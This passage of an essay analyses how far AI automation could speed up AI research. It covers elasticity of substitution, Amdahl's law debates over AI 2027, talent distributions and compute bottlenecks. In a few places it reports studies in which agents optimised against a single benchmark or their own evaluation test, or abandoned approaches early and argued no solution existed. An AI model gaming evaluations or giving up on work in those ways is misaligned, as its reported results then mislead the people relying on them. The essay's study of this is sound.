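Aghion and colleagues use Baumol's cost disease to explain the stability. William Baumol observed in 1967 that when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow ones take up a growing share of the economy. Farming became so productive that it is now a tiny part of a rich country's output. A Beethoven string quartet still takes four players as long to perform as it did in his day, but their pay has to keep up with what they could earn elsewhere, so concerts have become relatively expensive.

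The same thing happened in the hypothetical laboratory. Coding fell from 40% of staff hours to 8%, and analysing results rose from 20% to 40%, although each project involves no more analysis than before. As this continues, the overall pace depends less and less on what AI does well. Aghion and colleagues argue that growth is constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

They build this into a model by setting σ below 1. Automation then concentrates a fixed number of people on fewer tasks, which multiplies their effectiveness by (1 − *f*)^(−1/(1 − σ)), the expression derived above. When they apply the model to research, the output of new ideas eventually becomes proportional to the number of researchers times this factor. A single jump in automation gives research a one-off boost. For the factor to keep growing at a steady rate, machines have to take over a constant fraction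 of the *remaining* tasks every year, which adds nines at a constant rate.

One of their simulations, of the whole economy, follows this path. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, but capital's share of income levels off at around a third. People still earn about two thirds of all income for doing a share of the tasks that shrinks toward zero, because those tasks are in short supply. Measuring automation by capital's share of income would therefore make it look as if automation had stalled at around a third.

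### How strong is the evidence for weak links?

Everything above depends on whether σ is below 1, and by how much. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the fullest recent case that it is. The paper calls tasks "weak links" when σ is below 1, because every task is then essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is infinite. Its examples include the failed O-ring seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices extremely fast but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

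Jones and Tonetti first draw on studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Surveys of this literature typically find a median elasticity of about 0.5, and Jones and Tonetti cite two recent papers with estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. These figures reflect firms' ability to switch a task from people to machines as well as substitution between tasks, so they are higher than σ between tasks alone. Jones and Tonetti conclude that σ should be 0.5 or lower.

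The second piece is about computers, and I think most readers will find it easier to judge.

A modern chip has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, and the price of computing has fallen steeply. If σ were 1, these two changes would cancel out, and computers' share of income would stay constant, or rise as they took over more tasks. Their share rose in the late 1990s, from about 3.7% to 4.3%. Since 2000 it has fallen to 3.0%, even though computers now do far more, which would be expected if σ were below 1.

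This is decent evidence about the American economy over several decades, but much weaker evidence about an AI laboratory. Jones and Tonetti assume σ = 0.5 in their main calculations instead of estimating it, and none of their data separates the tasks within AI research. A research team can change its methods in a week, which suggests a higher σ than for a car factory. But a subtle bug in one step can make a whole experiment worthless, which suggests a lower σ.

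The speed-up depends heavily on the exact value of σ. In slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines did a third of the economy's work, measured by cost, in unlimited quantities. The increase is 14% at σ = 0.25, 50% at σ = 0.5, and 238% at σ = 0.75. They assume that the people doing the other tasks stay where they are and that nobody joins them, so this is the version of the formula with the power −σ/(1 − σ). The gains would be larger if people moved.

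The slides also estimate that, historically, machines have taken over around 2% of people's remaining tasks each year. At that rate, adding one nine takes more than a century. The estimate comes from asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, which the two economists call a "heroic measurement". Their projections of slow economic growth rest on these assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the gap between the two groups to their different views of weak links.

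### The argument over *AI 2027*

People who forecast AI have had the same disagreement, mostly without using the economists' terms. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues in which AI research speeds up enormously within a few years. The forecast behind it estimates how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, then divides by the speed-up that AI provides. For example, it estimates that people alone would need 19 years to get from a "superhuman AI researcher" to a "superintelligent" one. Dividing by the forecast's speed-up of 25 gives about nine months.

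The LessWrong essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objected to the forecast. The table shows each speed-up in the forecast and the largest share of work that could remain at human speed. The last two columns apply Amdahl's law, assuming all other work takes no time.

| Milestone | Speed-up | Most work that could stay at human speed | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 20% | 0.7 |
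| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 4% | 1.4 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 0.05% | 3.3 |

If AI can't speed up a job that takes one hour in every 2,000, the work as a whole can't become more than 2,000 times faster. The essayist doubted that AI would cover the work so completely. Besides running experiments, AI research includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and subjects such as law or business may each need their own experts. In the essayist's experience, Amdahl's law often becomes a problem when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

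*AI 2027* anticipated this. It considers a hypothetical AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to a factor of 2. But if the AI also chooses much better experiments, researchers learn more from each one, and progress can more than double. For instance, if the experiments are three times as informative, running twice as many gives six times the progress.

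That point about quality is sound, and Amdahl's law leaves it out because it assumes the same project is finished sooner. The essayist replied that the forecasters' example works by treating progress as the product of two factors, while real research involves many activities and overall progress isn't simply their product. In the economists' terms, the example resembles σ = 1, and the essayist thought σ was lower. The essayist added that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire after it can carry them out.

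#### Milestones that rule out bottlenecks

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, changed the essayist's mind by replying that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant ability. A superhuman AI researcher has to outdo all human researchers, including at whatever task would otherwise be the bottleneck. One of the forecasters agreed with the general idea but thought it slightly too strict, since the AI could be a little worse than people at a few activities.

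The limit on the speed-up depends on the definition of a superhuman AI researcher. The essayist suggested splitting AI research into 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, with AI giving little help on ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so the speed-up can't exceed 100. A commenter answered that a superhuman AI researcher, as the forecast defines it, also works 30 times as fast as a person. Even if it only matches people's quality on the ten activities, it finishes them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit to 3,000.

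*Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once AI reached each milestone, but said that defining the milestones so broadly might put them further away. Greenblatt thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match or beat the best people at basically everything except vision, and people would have to build it without such a system's help.

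The reply defends the forecast's large speed-ups by placing them after the last bottleneck is gone. It doesn't show that partial automation produces them, so the original objection still applies to a company where AI does 80% or 90% of the work today.

A commenter under the follow-up took a different approach, imagining an AI company with only 300 employees, all of mediocre ability, who think and write code at a hundredth of normal speed. Even with the same computing power as OpenAI, this company would surely make much slower progress. The commenter argued that if worse and slower researchers can hold a company back that much, better and faster ones should be able to speed it up.

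Amdahl's law gives a reason for doubt, because under it slowing down part of the work has a much larger effect than speeding it up by the same factor. If thinking and coding are half the work, making them 100 times slower makes the project about 50 times slower, but making them 100 times faster doesn't quite double its speed. At σ = 1, the project would slow down or speed up by a factor of 10. The thought experiment is therefore persuasive only to someone who already thinks that σ is close to 1, or that researchers' thinking and coding are nearly all of the work. The commenter acknowledged that the symmetry might fail but doubted that it would fail badly. The essayist still suspected that other activities would limit the speed-up.

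#### Switching to the work that AI speeds up

Another reply to the Amdahl objection is that researchers can change what they work on. Suppose two lines of research are equally good ways of making AI more efficient, and researchers divide their time evenly between them. AI makes work on the first 30 times as fast but doesn't help with the second. If researchers keep the same mix of results, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1.9. If they drop the second line and put all their time into the first, they could get up to 30 times as much done. The best ideas in the first line would run out sooner, so the real gain would be smaller, but it could still be more than tenfold.

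This works because the two lines are substitutes, with σ far above 1. The steps within each line can't replace each other so easily. A team can abandon one approach to training models for another, but it can't stop analysing its results and write more code instead. AI research probably has a high σ between projects and a low σ between the steps of a project. If so, the speed-up depends on finding whole lines of research that AI can do from beginning to end. If every line includes a step that AI can't do, such as deciding whether a surprising result is real, switching lines doesn't avoid the bottleneck.

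## Testing whether the best researchers set the pace

The LessWrong commenter who preferred the log scale assumed that a few researchers account for most progress and that AI will take over their work last. If both assumptions are true, a company can hand almost all of its research to AI and still go no faster than its few best researchers allow. Scientists have been collecting evidence on the first assumption for a century, though mostly in fields other than AI. The most direct tests of the second assumption date from 2026.

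### How unequal research output is

In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), the statistician Alfred Lotka counted how many papers individual chemists and physicists had written. The number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*², a pattern now known as Lotka's law. For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 had two, 11 had three and one had ten.

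The physicist William Shockley did a similar analysis of large American laboratories in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957). Researchers' output was roughly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm followed a bell curve. Shockley suggested that publishing takes several abilities, such as finding a good problem and recognising a worthwhile result, and that a researcher's output depends on the product of these abilities. With eight such abilities, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at each one would publish about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

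If Shockley was right, very large gaps in output don't require geniuses, and AI could narrow the gaps before it replaces anybody. If AI did four of the eight steps equally well for everyone, the better researcher's advantage would shrink from 26-fold to about 5-fold (1.5⁴).

Paper counts probably exaggerate how much individuals differ. Famous scientists attract money and students, and put their names on work that other people mostly did. The technicians who kept the equipment running often get no credit. The unexpected deaths of leading scientists provide a cleaner test. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) examined 112 such deaths in the life sciences and found that the output of the scientists' collaborators, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and stayed down.

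The fields themselves did surprisingly well after a star scientist died. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin followed the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. Collaborators published less in the field afterwards, but outsiders published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Some outsiders had apparently stayed away while the star was alive. This is good evidence that a field can replace any one leader, but much weaker evidence about losing all the leaders at once, which is closer to the case the log-scale argument is about.

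Comparable figures for AI companies don't seem to exist. Coelho, a LessWrong user, asked how many of the best technical researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier AI, and whether one could assume about 10,000 researchers whose contributions follow an 80/20 rule. That assumption is a conjecture, but a useful one to work through.

### The 80/20 case

Under an 80/20 rule, the top 20% of people produce 80% of the output. A Pareto distribution repeats this pattern within the top group, so the top 20% of the top 20% produce 80% of the 80%, and so on. The share of output from the top fraction *p* of people is then *p*^0.139, with the exponent set so that 0.2^0.139 equals 0.8. This distribution is slightly less unequal than Lotka's law.

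| People AI has replaced, from the bottom up | Output those people made | Output from the people left | Nines, counting people | Nines, counting output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27% | 73% | 1 | 0.14 |
| 99% | 47% | 53% | 2 | 0.28 |
| 99.9% | 62% | 38% | 3 | 0.42 |

Replacing the bottom 90% of people replaces only 27% of the output. The next 9% of people account for another 20%, and the 0.9% after that for 14%. A logarithmic count of people is therefore a decent guide to output, while a linear count is badly misleading. This is the best support for the ladder of ability from the distribution of talent. It doesn't support applying nines to the share of code or hours, because the table is based on the assumption that AI replaces people strictly from the bottom up.

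As for Coelho's question, the top 0.67% of people, or 67 out of 10,000 researchers, produce half the output. Their departure would halve progress only if progress is the sum of individual contributions and nobody else takes over their work, which the studies of scientists' deaths make doubtful.

### Adding contributions up or using only the best

Suppose 100 average researchers each find a change that cuts the cost of training a model by 1%, and one excellent researcher finds a change that cuts it by 30%. If the company can use all the changes together, the average researchers' changes cut the cost by a combined 63%, compared with 30% for the excellent researcher's. If all 101 changes are rival designs for the same component, the company can use only one, so it picks the 30% design and the average researchers contribute nothing to the reduction.

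The same difference affects how much cheap AI researchers would increase output. In the 80/20 case, suppose AI replaces the bottom 90% of people and produces ten times as much as they did. If contributions add up, total output rises from 100 to about 340, although the top 10% work no faster than before. If only the best idea counts, and it always comes from the top 10%, output stays the same.

Large numbers of average researchers can still help when only the best idea counts, because the best of many attempts tends to be better than the best of a few. How much they help depends on how the quality of their ideas is distributed. If it follows a bell curve, the best of 100 ideas is typically about 2.5 standard deviations (a measure of spread) above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is about 3.9. An idea six standard deviations above the mean would take around a billion attempts. If quality follows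 the 80/20 distribution instead, ten times as many attempts make the best idea about seven times as good, so more attempts are nearly as useful as more talent.

This assumes that somebody can tell which of the 10,000 ideas is best. In AI research, finding out usually takes an experiment. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues from this that AI researchers of human quality will add little. Companies already lack the computing power to test all their ideas, and running an AI researcher uses some of that computing power. The article concludes that a company should run no copies of an AI researcher whose ideas are no better than those of the best human researcher.

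That seems too strong, because the best human researcher doesn't have time to design every experiment. If a company can run 100 experiments a month and its best researcher has time to design ten of them, an AI of equal ability could improve the other 90. An AI with worse ideas could also be worth running if it catches a bug that would have ruined an experiment, or gets the same answer from a smaller one. The argument is stronger when experiments are the constraint and the AI's ideas are no better than an average colleague's.

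Those who disagree point out that most research is routine labour, and that the best researchers depend on it. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. Some of their descriptions suggested that AI able to do the engineering could handle the work that fills at least half of their hours. High-level planning took relatively little of their time, but they considered it crucial to a project's productivity.

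That finding can support either side. Automating the routine hours gives the best researchers more time, but a bad plan wastes all the hours that follow it. All eight expected that over the next five years AI would take over implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than forming hypotheses or analysing results.

### Research taste

AI researchers call the ability to choose good experiments "research taste". The LessWrong essay *You can't skip exploration* lists it as one of three factors that determine how much a researcher learns, along with how many experiments they run and how much they learn from each. Extra copies of an AI can run more experiments if there is enough computing power, but they still need taste to choose the right ones.

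*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind *AI 2027*, gives taste a large role. It divides research into selecting experiments, which includes interpreting them, and implementing them. Its fivefold speed-up for a superhuman coder assumes that AI writes code about 100 times as fast as people do, while people still select the experiments. Its 25-fold speed-up requires an AI that also selects experiments as well as the best researcher does.

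They expect selection to be harder to automate, partly because a program can check whether code passes its tests but not whether an experiment was worth running. But they give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already match or nearly match the best human researchers, since people have a poor record of guessing which skills will be hard to automate.

In their later model, introduced in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), someone three standard deviations above the median researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste in choosing experiments. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.55, and an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have about 50 times the median researcher's taste (3.7³). The model's limit on how good taste can get lowers that figure. A survey of 12 people gives some support for a steady ratio within the human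 range, but nobody has data beyond it.

The model also averages taste over a company's research staff, which is harder to defend. If the top 0.3% have 3.7 times the median taste, they contribute only about 1% of the average. In practice, they often choose what everyone else works on, so their judgement affects far more than 1% of the experiments. Averaging assumes that researchers' contributions add up, and someone who thinks the best researchers set the pace rejects that assumption.

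Testing whether AI has taste yet is difficult because experts disagree about which choices show good taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced researchers compare proposals for AI safety research that a Claude model had written. At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed their disagreements in pairs, counting only judgements they felt strongly about. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals with especially clear differences in score. Human researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

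The gap between people and AI is real but rather small, given a margin of error of about ten percentage points on each model's score. The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a test based on outcomes instead, ranking papers by how quickly other papers cite them, though citations also favor fashionable subjects. The initial 53% is probably the most informative number. If experienced researchers can barely agree on which proposals are better, then either taste is less decisive than its proponents believe or most experienced researchers don't have much of it.

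### A laboratory staffed only with top researchers

Based on the *AI 2027* survey of AI researchers, one estimate is that an AI company would progress about 2.5 times as fast if everyone there were as good as its best researchers. If everyone started at median ability, the same change would make progress 6.25 times as fast, so the real company already progresses 2.5 times as fast as the median one.

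These numbers look small beside the 80/20 case, in which people in the top 1% each produce 53 times the average. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) also expects the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones. But a company of researchers each worth 30 average ones wouldn't necessarily go 30 times as fast, because they would duplicate one another's work and compete for the same computing power. In Forethought's model, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8 times (30^0.3), and having 53 times as many speeds it up 3.3 times.

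Even if research talent is as unequal as the 80/20 rule implies, a laboratory staffed entirely by top researchers can still be only two or three times as fast. This weakens the idea that top people alone determine the speed of research. An AI that matched the best researcher, but was no faster or more numerous than the staff it replaced, would speed up research by a factor of about 2.5. *AI 2027* reaches a factor of 25 by also assuming that the AI works 30 times as fast as a person and that the company runs 30 copies for each of its researchers.

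The problem with treating talent as extra staff is that perhaps no number of average physicists could have done Einstein's work. Forethought uses this sort of conversion anyway, counting an improvement in ability as equal to the number of extra copies that would speed up progress by the same amount.

One can defend the extrapolation by taking small steps. Suppose a team that is one standard deviation better achieves as much as an average team three times its size, and that this makes progress 1.5 times as fast. After six such steps, progress is about 11 times as fast, which on paper equals having 729 times as many people. The argument requires only that the sixth step helps as much as the first, not that 729 times as many average people could really make progress that fast. The last steps could help less than the first, or they could help more, because the very best person may find ideas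 that nobody else would have found.

### Research that nobody can score automatically

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the tables of data a model learned from. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model and separate money for computing power. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded what the agents wrote.

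The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no technical help. This surprised the study's collaborators, since 9 of 11 had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ones, but the agents responded badly when those ideas ran into trouble. The agent working on personas had planned about 40 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours based on small experiments, and spent most of the remaining time arguing that no solution of this kind existed. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

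The agents also had AI reviewers, which caught many of the faults that the authors later found. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same failures appeared.

This is the best direct evidence so far for the claim that engineering gets automated before judgement. But it comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the text and had their own answers, which they may have preferred. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

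The study provides less evidence about top researchers. The people who outperformed the agents were competent specialists with months to spend on a question, and the results don't show that they were in the top 1%. If AI lacks a kind of judgement that most trained researchers have, then many people besides a few top researchers can currently supply it, and a company could relieve some of the bottleneck by hiring.

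### Research that a benchmark can score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's research programme, points the other way. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Teams of five agents, also running on Opus 4.8, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and saw its scores on several benchmarks. They could read one another's results and had up to 48 hours. A method didn't count if it damaged the model's general abilities.

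For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't see their ideas' scores and revise them, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. With 30 human ideas spread over seven behaviours, each human figure is the best of about four. Even if the quality of human and agent ideas followed the same bell curve, the best of 150 would typically beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. The result therefore shows that many easily produced ideas can beat a few expert ones when trying an idea takes half an hour and a benchmark picks the winner. It doesn't show that the agents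 have better ideas.

Chen and colleagues also made a second comparison, whose result is harder to dismiss. They started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no detectable difference. The agents in both groups had read the same survey of earlier research, so they may already have known most of what the people could tell them. The people may also not have been the strongest researchers in the field. Still, if a lack of expert direction were what limited this kind of work, the human ideas should have helped at least a little.

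The agents did this through persistent small improvements, without much variety in their methods. On flattery, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, and teams that explored more widely did no better.

In an experiment closer to a real company's work, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training. Sonnet had used the same test to improve its data, so the true gap is probably larger.

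How much these results matter for take-off depends on how much AI research can be scored cheaply and reliably. Work on making a training run faster can be, but deciding which new kind of model to build mostly can't, at least until the company has spent a lot of money building it. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is of each kind.

People can also use their judgement to build benchmarks that turn unscored research into scored research. In Anthropic's study, people chose the ten behaviours and the set of benchmarks for each. When the agents had only one benchmark to score well on, their methods failed to generalise beyond it. Choosing several good benchmarks takes far fewer hours than running 1,601 methods, but the agents' higher scores would have meant very little without that choice.

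## Allowing for computing power and waiting time

The AI agents in Anthropic's study could test an idea in half an hour on a single chip. In 48 hours, an agent had time to run 96 tests in a row and learn from each before starting the next. If each test had taken a week on a thousand chips, 96 tests in a row would have taken nearly two years, however clever the agents were.

Neither measure of automation would reflect that difference, because both count only labour. A company could automate every task its people do, which is 100% on the linear measure and infinitely many nines on the logarithmic one, and still have to wait for its experiments. To estimate how fast its research goes, we also need to know how much experiment compute it has (the computing power used to test research ideas) and how long its experiments take.

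### Labour and compute as separate inputs

Economists combine labour and experiment compute with the same kind of formula that they use to combine tasks. Write *L* for labour and *K* for experiment compute, both equal to 1 today, and *γ* for the weight of compute. Then

speed of research = (*γK*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which can differ from the elasticity between research tasks. If σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks to zero as labour grows without limit, just as the terms for automated tasks did. With *K* still at 1, the speed of research approaches *γ*^(σ/(σ − 1)). When both inputs have a weight of ½, this limit is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). At σ = 0.5 the limit is 2, so an unlimited supply of free AI researchers would only double the speed of research.

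The table uses equal weights and fixed compute. It also assumes that AI does its part of the labour instantly, so that automating 90% of it multiplies labour by 10.

| Share of labour automated | Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100% | no limit | 2 | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

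At σ = 1, each nine multiplies the speed of research by 3.2 instead of 10. At lower values of σ, each successive nine multiplies it by a smaller factor than the one before. Even if each nine does make labour ten times as effective, someone who prefers the logarithmic measure for that reason can badly overestimate how much the third nine speeds up research.

At today's levels of automation, σ hardly matters but the weights do. The hours that AI saved at Anthropic in August would give a speed-up of roughly 1.15 to 1.7 if labour were the only input. With equal weights and no extra compute, that falls to between 1.07 and 1.3 for any σ in the table. (The opposite limit exists too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the ceiling on research when compute is unlimited but people still have to do some of the tasks.)

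The middle values of σ come from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is one that needs no additional hardware. Sceptics of such an explosion cite an estimate of about 0.7 for American manufacturing, which implies a maximum speed-up of about sixfold. Economists' estimates for other industries imply maximums from about twofold to 100-fold.

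Forethought expects σ to be higher in AI research, most likely between 0.83 and 1. In the studies of other industries, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands. Firms also get better at using abundant labour when they have time to change their methods, and fast AI researchers might reorganise their work within weeks. The estimates also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence.

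These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figure, but they don't establish a better one. The lower end of Forethought's range rests largely on a judgement that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and a ceiling below 30 is somewhat implausible. Even with σ that high, Forethought gives only a 10% to 40% chance that better algorithms alone could raise effective training compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) 100,000-fold within a year.

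### Estimates from four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of AI companies. Computing power has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more that companies increased their compute per employee in response, the higher σ must be. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

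The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes and remove the ceiling. Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company can run at about the size of its largest models. Those models have grown so quickly that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though computing power has become cheaper. Companies paid for the experiments anyway, as they would if nothing could replace them. With this measure, the estimate falls to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

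The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This is the biggest problem for the version with frontier experiments, because it means that the number of those experiments a company can run never changes. Training compute is also one of the variables used to explain research compute per employee in the regression, even though the assumption makes it exactly three times research compute. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong.

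The baseline also has problems. Its headcounts include operations staff, and many of its wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They call the results similar, although only 0.89 implies a ceiling. With equal weights, though, that ceiling would be around 300, too high to matter for a long time.

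Companies' rising spending on compute seems to offer a simpler test. If labour and compute were hard to substitute for each other, compute's share of the budget should shrink as it gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

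But spending would also rise if frontier experiments were the bottleneck, because a company whose largest models keep growing has to pay more for the same number of experiments. Epoch's figures include the compute used to serve customers and leave out salaries. The figures are some evidence against a low σ between labour and raw compute, but almost none against a bottleneck in frontier experiments.

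A lot depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models, and sometimes they don't. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, but might have done nothing for GPT-2. But Forethought points out that over the past decade the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. A company could also stop enlarging its models for a while and learn what it can at the current size, where each experiment would need less compute as algorithms improved.

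### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies were asked to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each of their colleagues. In this scenario, each copy has the same skills as the original and thinks 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing at its usual rate, and the company has enough extra compute to run the copies.

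| Researcher | Progress at the normal pace | Time needed with 900 times the labour | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2 to 2.5 |
| | 30 years | 10 years | 3 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | about 4 months | 10 |
| | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5 to 3.3 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |
| | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5 to 10 |

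Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times faster and stresses how uncertain the researchers were. Most named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. They disagreed widely about how far good labour could get around it. One thought that running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible would speed up the experimental part of a project by 5%, and another thought it would make that part ten times faster.

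In the formula with equal weights, 900 times the labour doubles the speed of research at σ = 0.5 and multiplies it by 20 at about σ = 0.93. The interviews are therefore consistent with most of the values that economists and forecasters debate. They are evidence against the view that abundant labour would change almost nothing, and against the view that 900 times the labour would speed up research in proportion. However, the interviews covered only five people, all from the interviewers' own professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

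### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* develops the symmetry argument of the LessWrong commenter who imagined a company with 300 slow, mediocre employees. It compares three companies with the same total compute. The last row of the table follows from the others.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
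| Technical staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Nobody above today's median | Like a frontier AI company | All world-class |
| Total compute, in years of one H100 chip | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| Chips for each researcher at work | about 650,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they fit 50 years of work into one. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its time or less to match SlowCorp's total progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so AutomatedCorp should make progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. To allow for duplicated work, they make AutomatedCorp's staff 50 times as large as NormalCorp's, while SlowCorp's staff is only a fifth the size of NormalCorp's.

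The formula shows how much depends on the symmetry. Suppose cutting labour by some factor makes a company ten times slower. Increasing labour by the same factor makes it ten times faster at σ = 1, 3.2 times faster at σ = 0.71, and only 1.9 times faster at σ = 0.5. A sceptic can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect little from AutomatedCorp. SlowCorp's researchers would have 650,000 chips each, far more than they could use, whereas AutomatedCorp's would have one chip each and would probably face a long queue.

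Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this with an example about wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows much less wheat, but one with a hundred times its usual water grows hardly any more. They doubt that AI research is similarly balanced, with less of an input hurting a lot and more hardly helping. The compute available to it has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, and both compute and researchers' labor have remained useful. They also imagine aliens who have the same computers as people but think 50 times more slowly. The aliens could argue that faster researchers wouldn't help them much, but human progress suggests that they would be wrong.

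The best objection is that raw compute, which grew ten-million-fold, may be the wrong input to measure. Progress may depend instead on the number of near-frontier experiments, which has not grown as fast because each one now needs more compute. If so, there is no historical example of labour and experiments getting far out of balance, so history can't show that research would go on speeding up if they did. People may not be in the aliens' position either. One of Forethought's interviewees said that a shortage of compute was already delaying experiments, which would be unlikely at SlowCorp.

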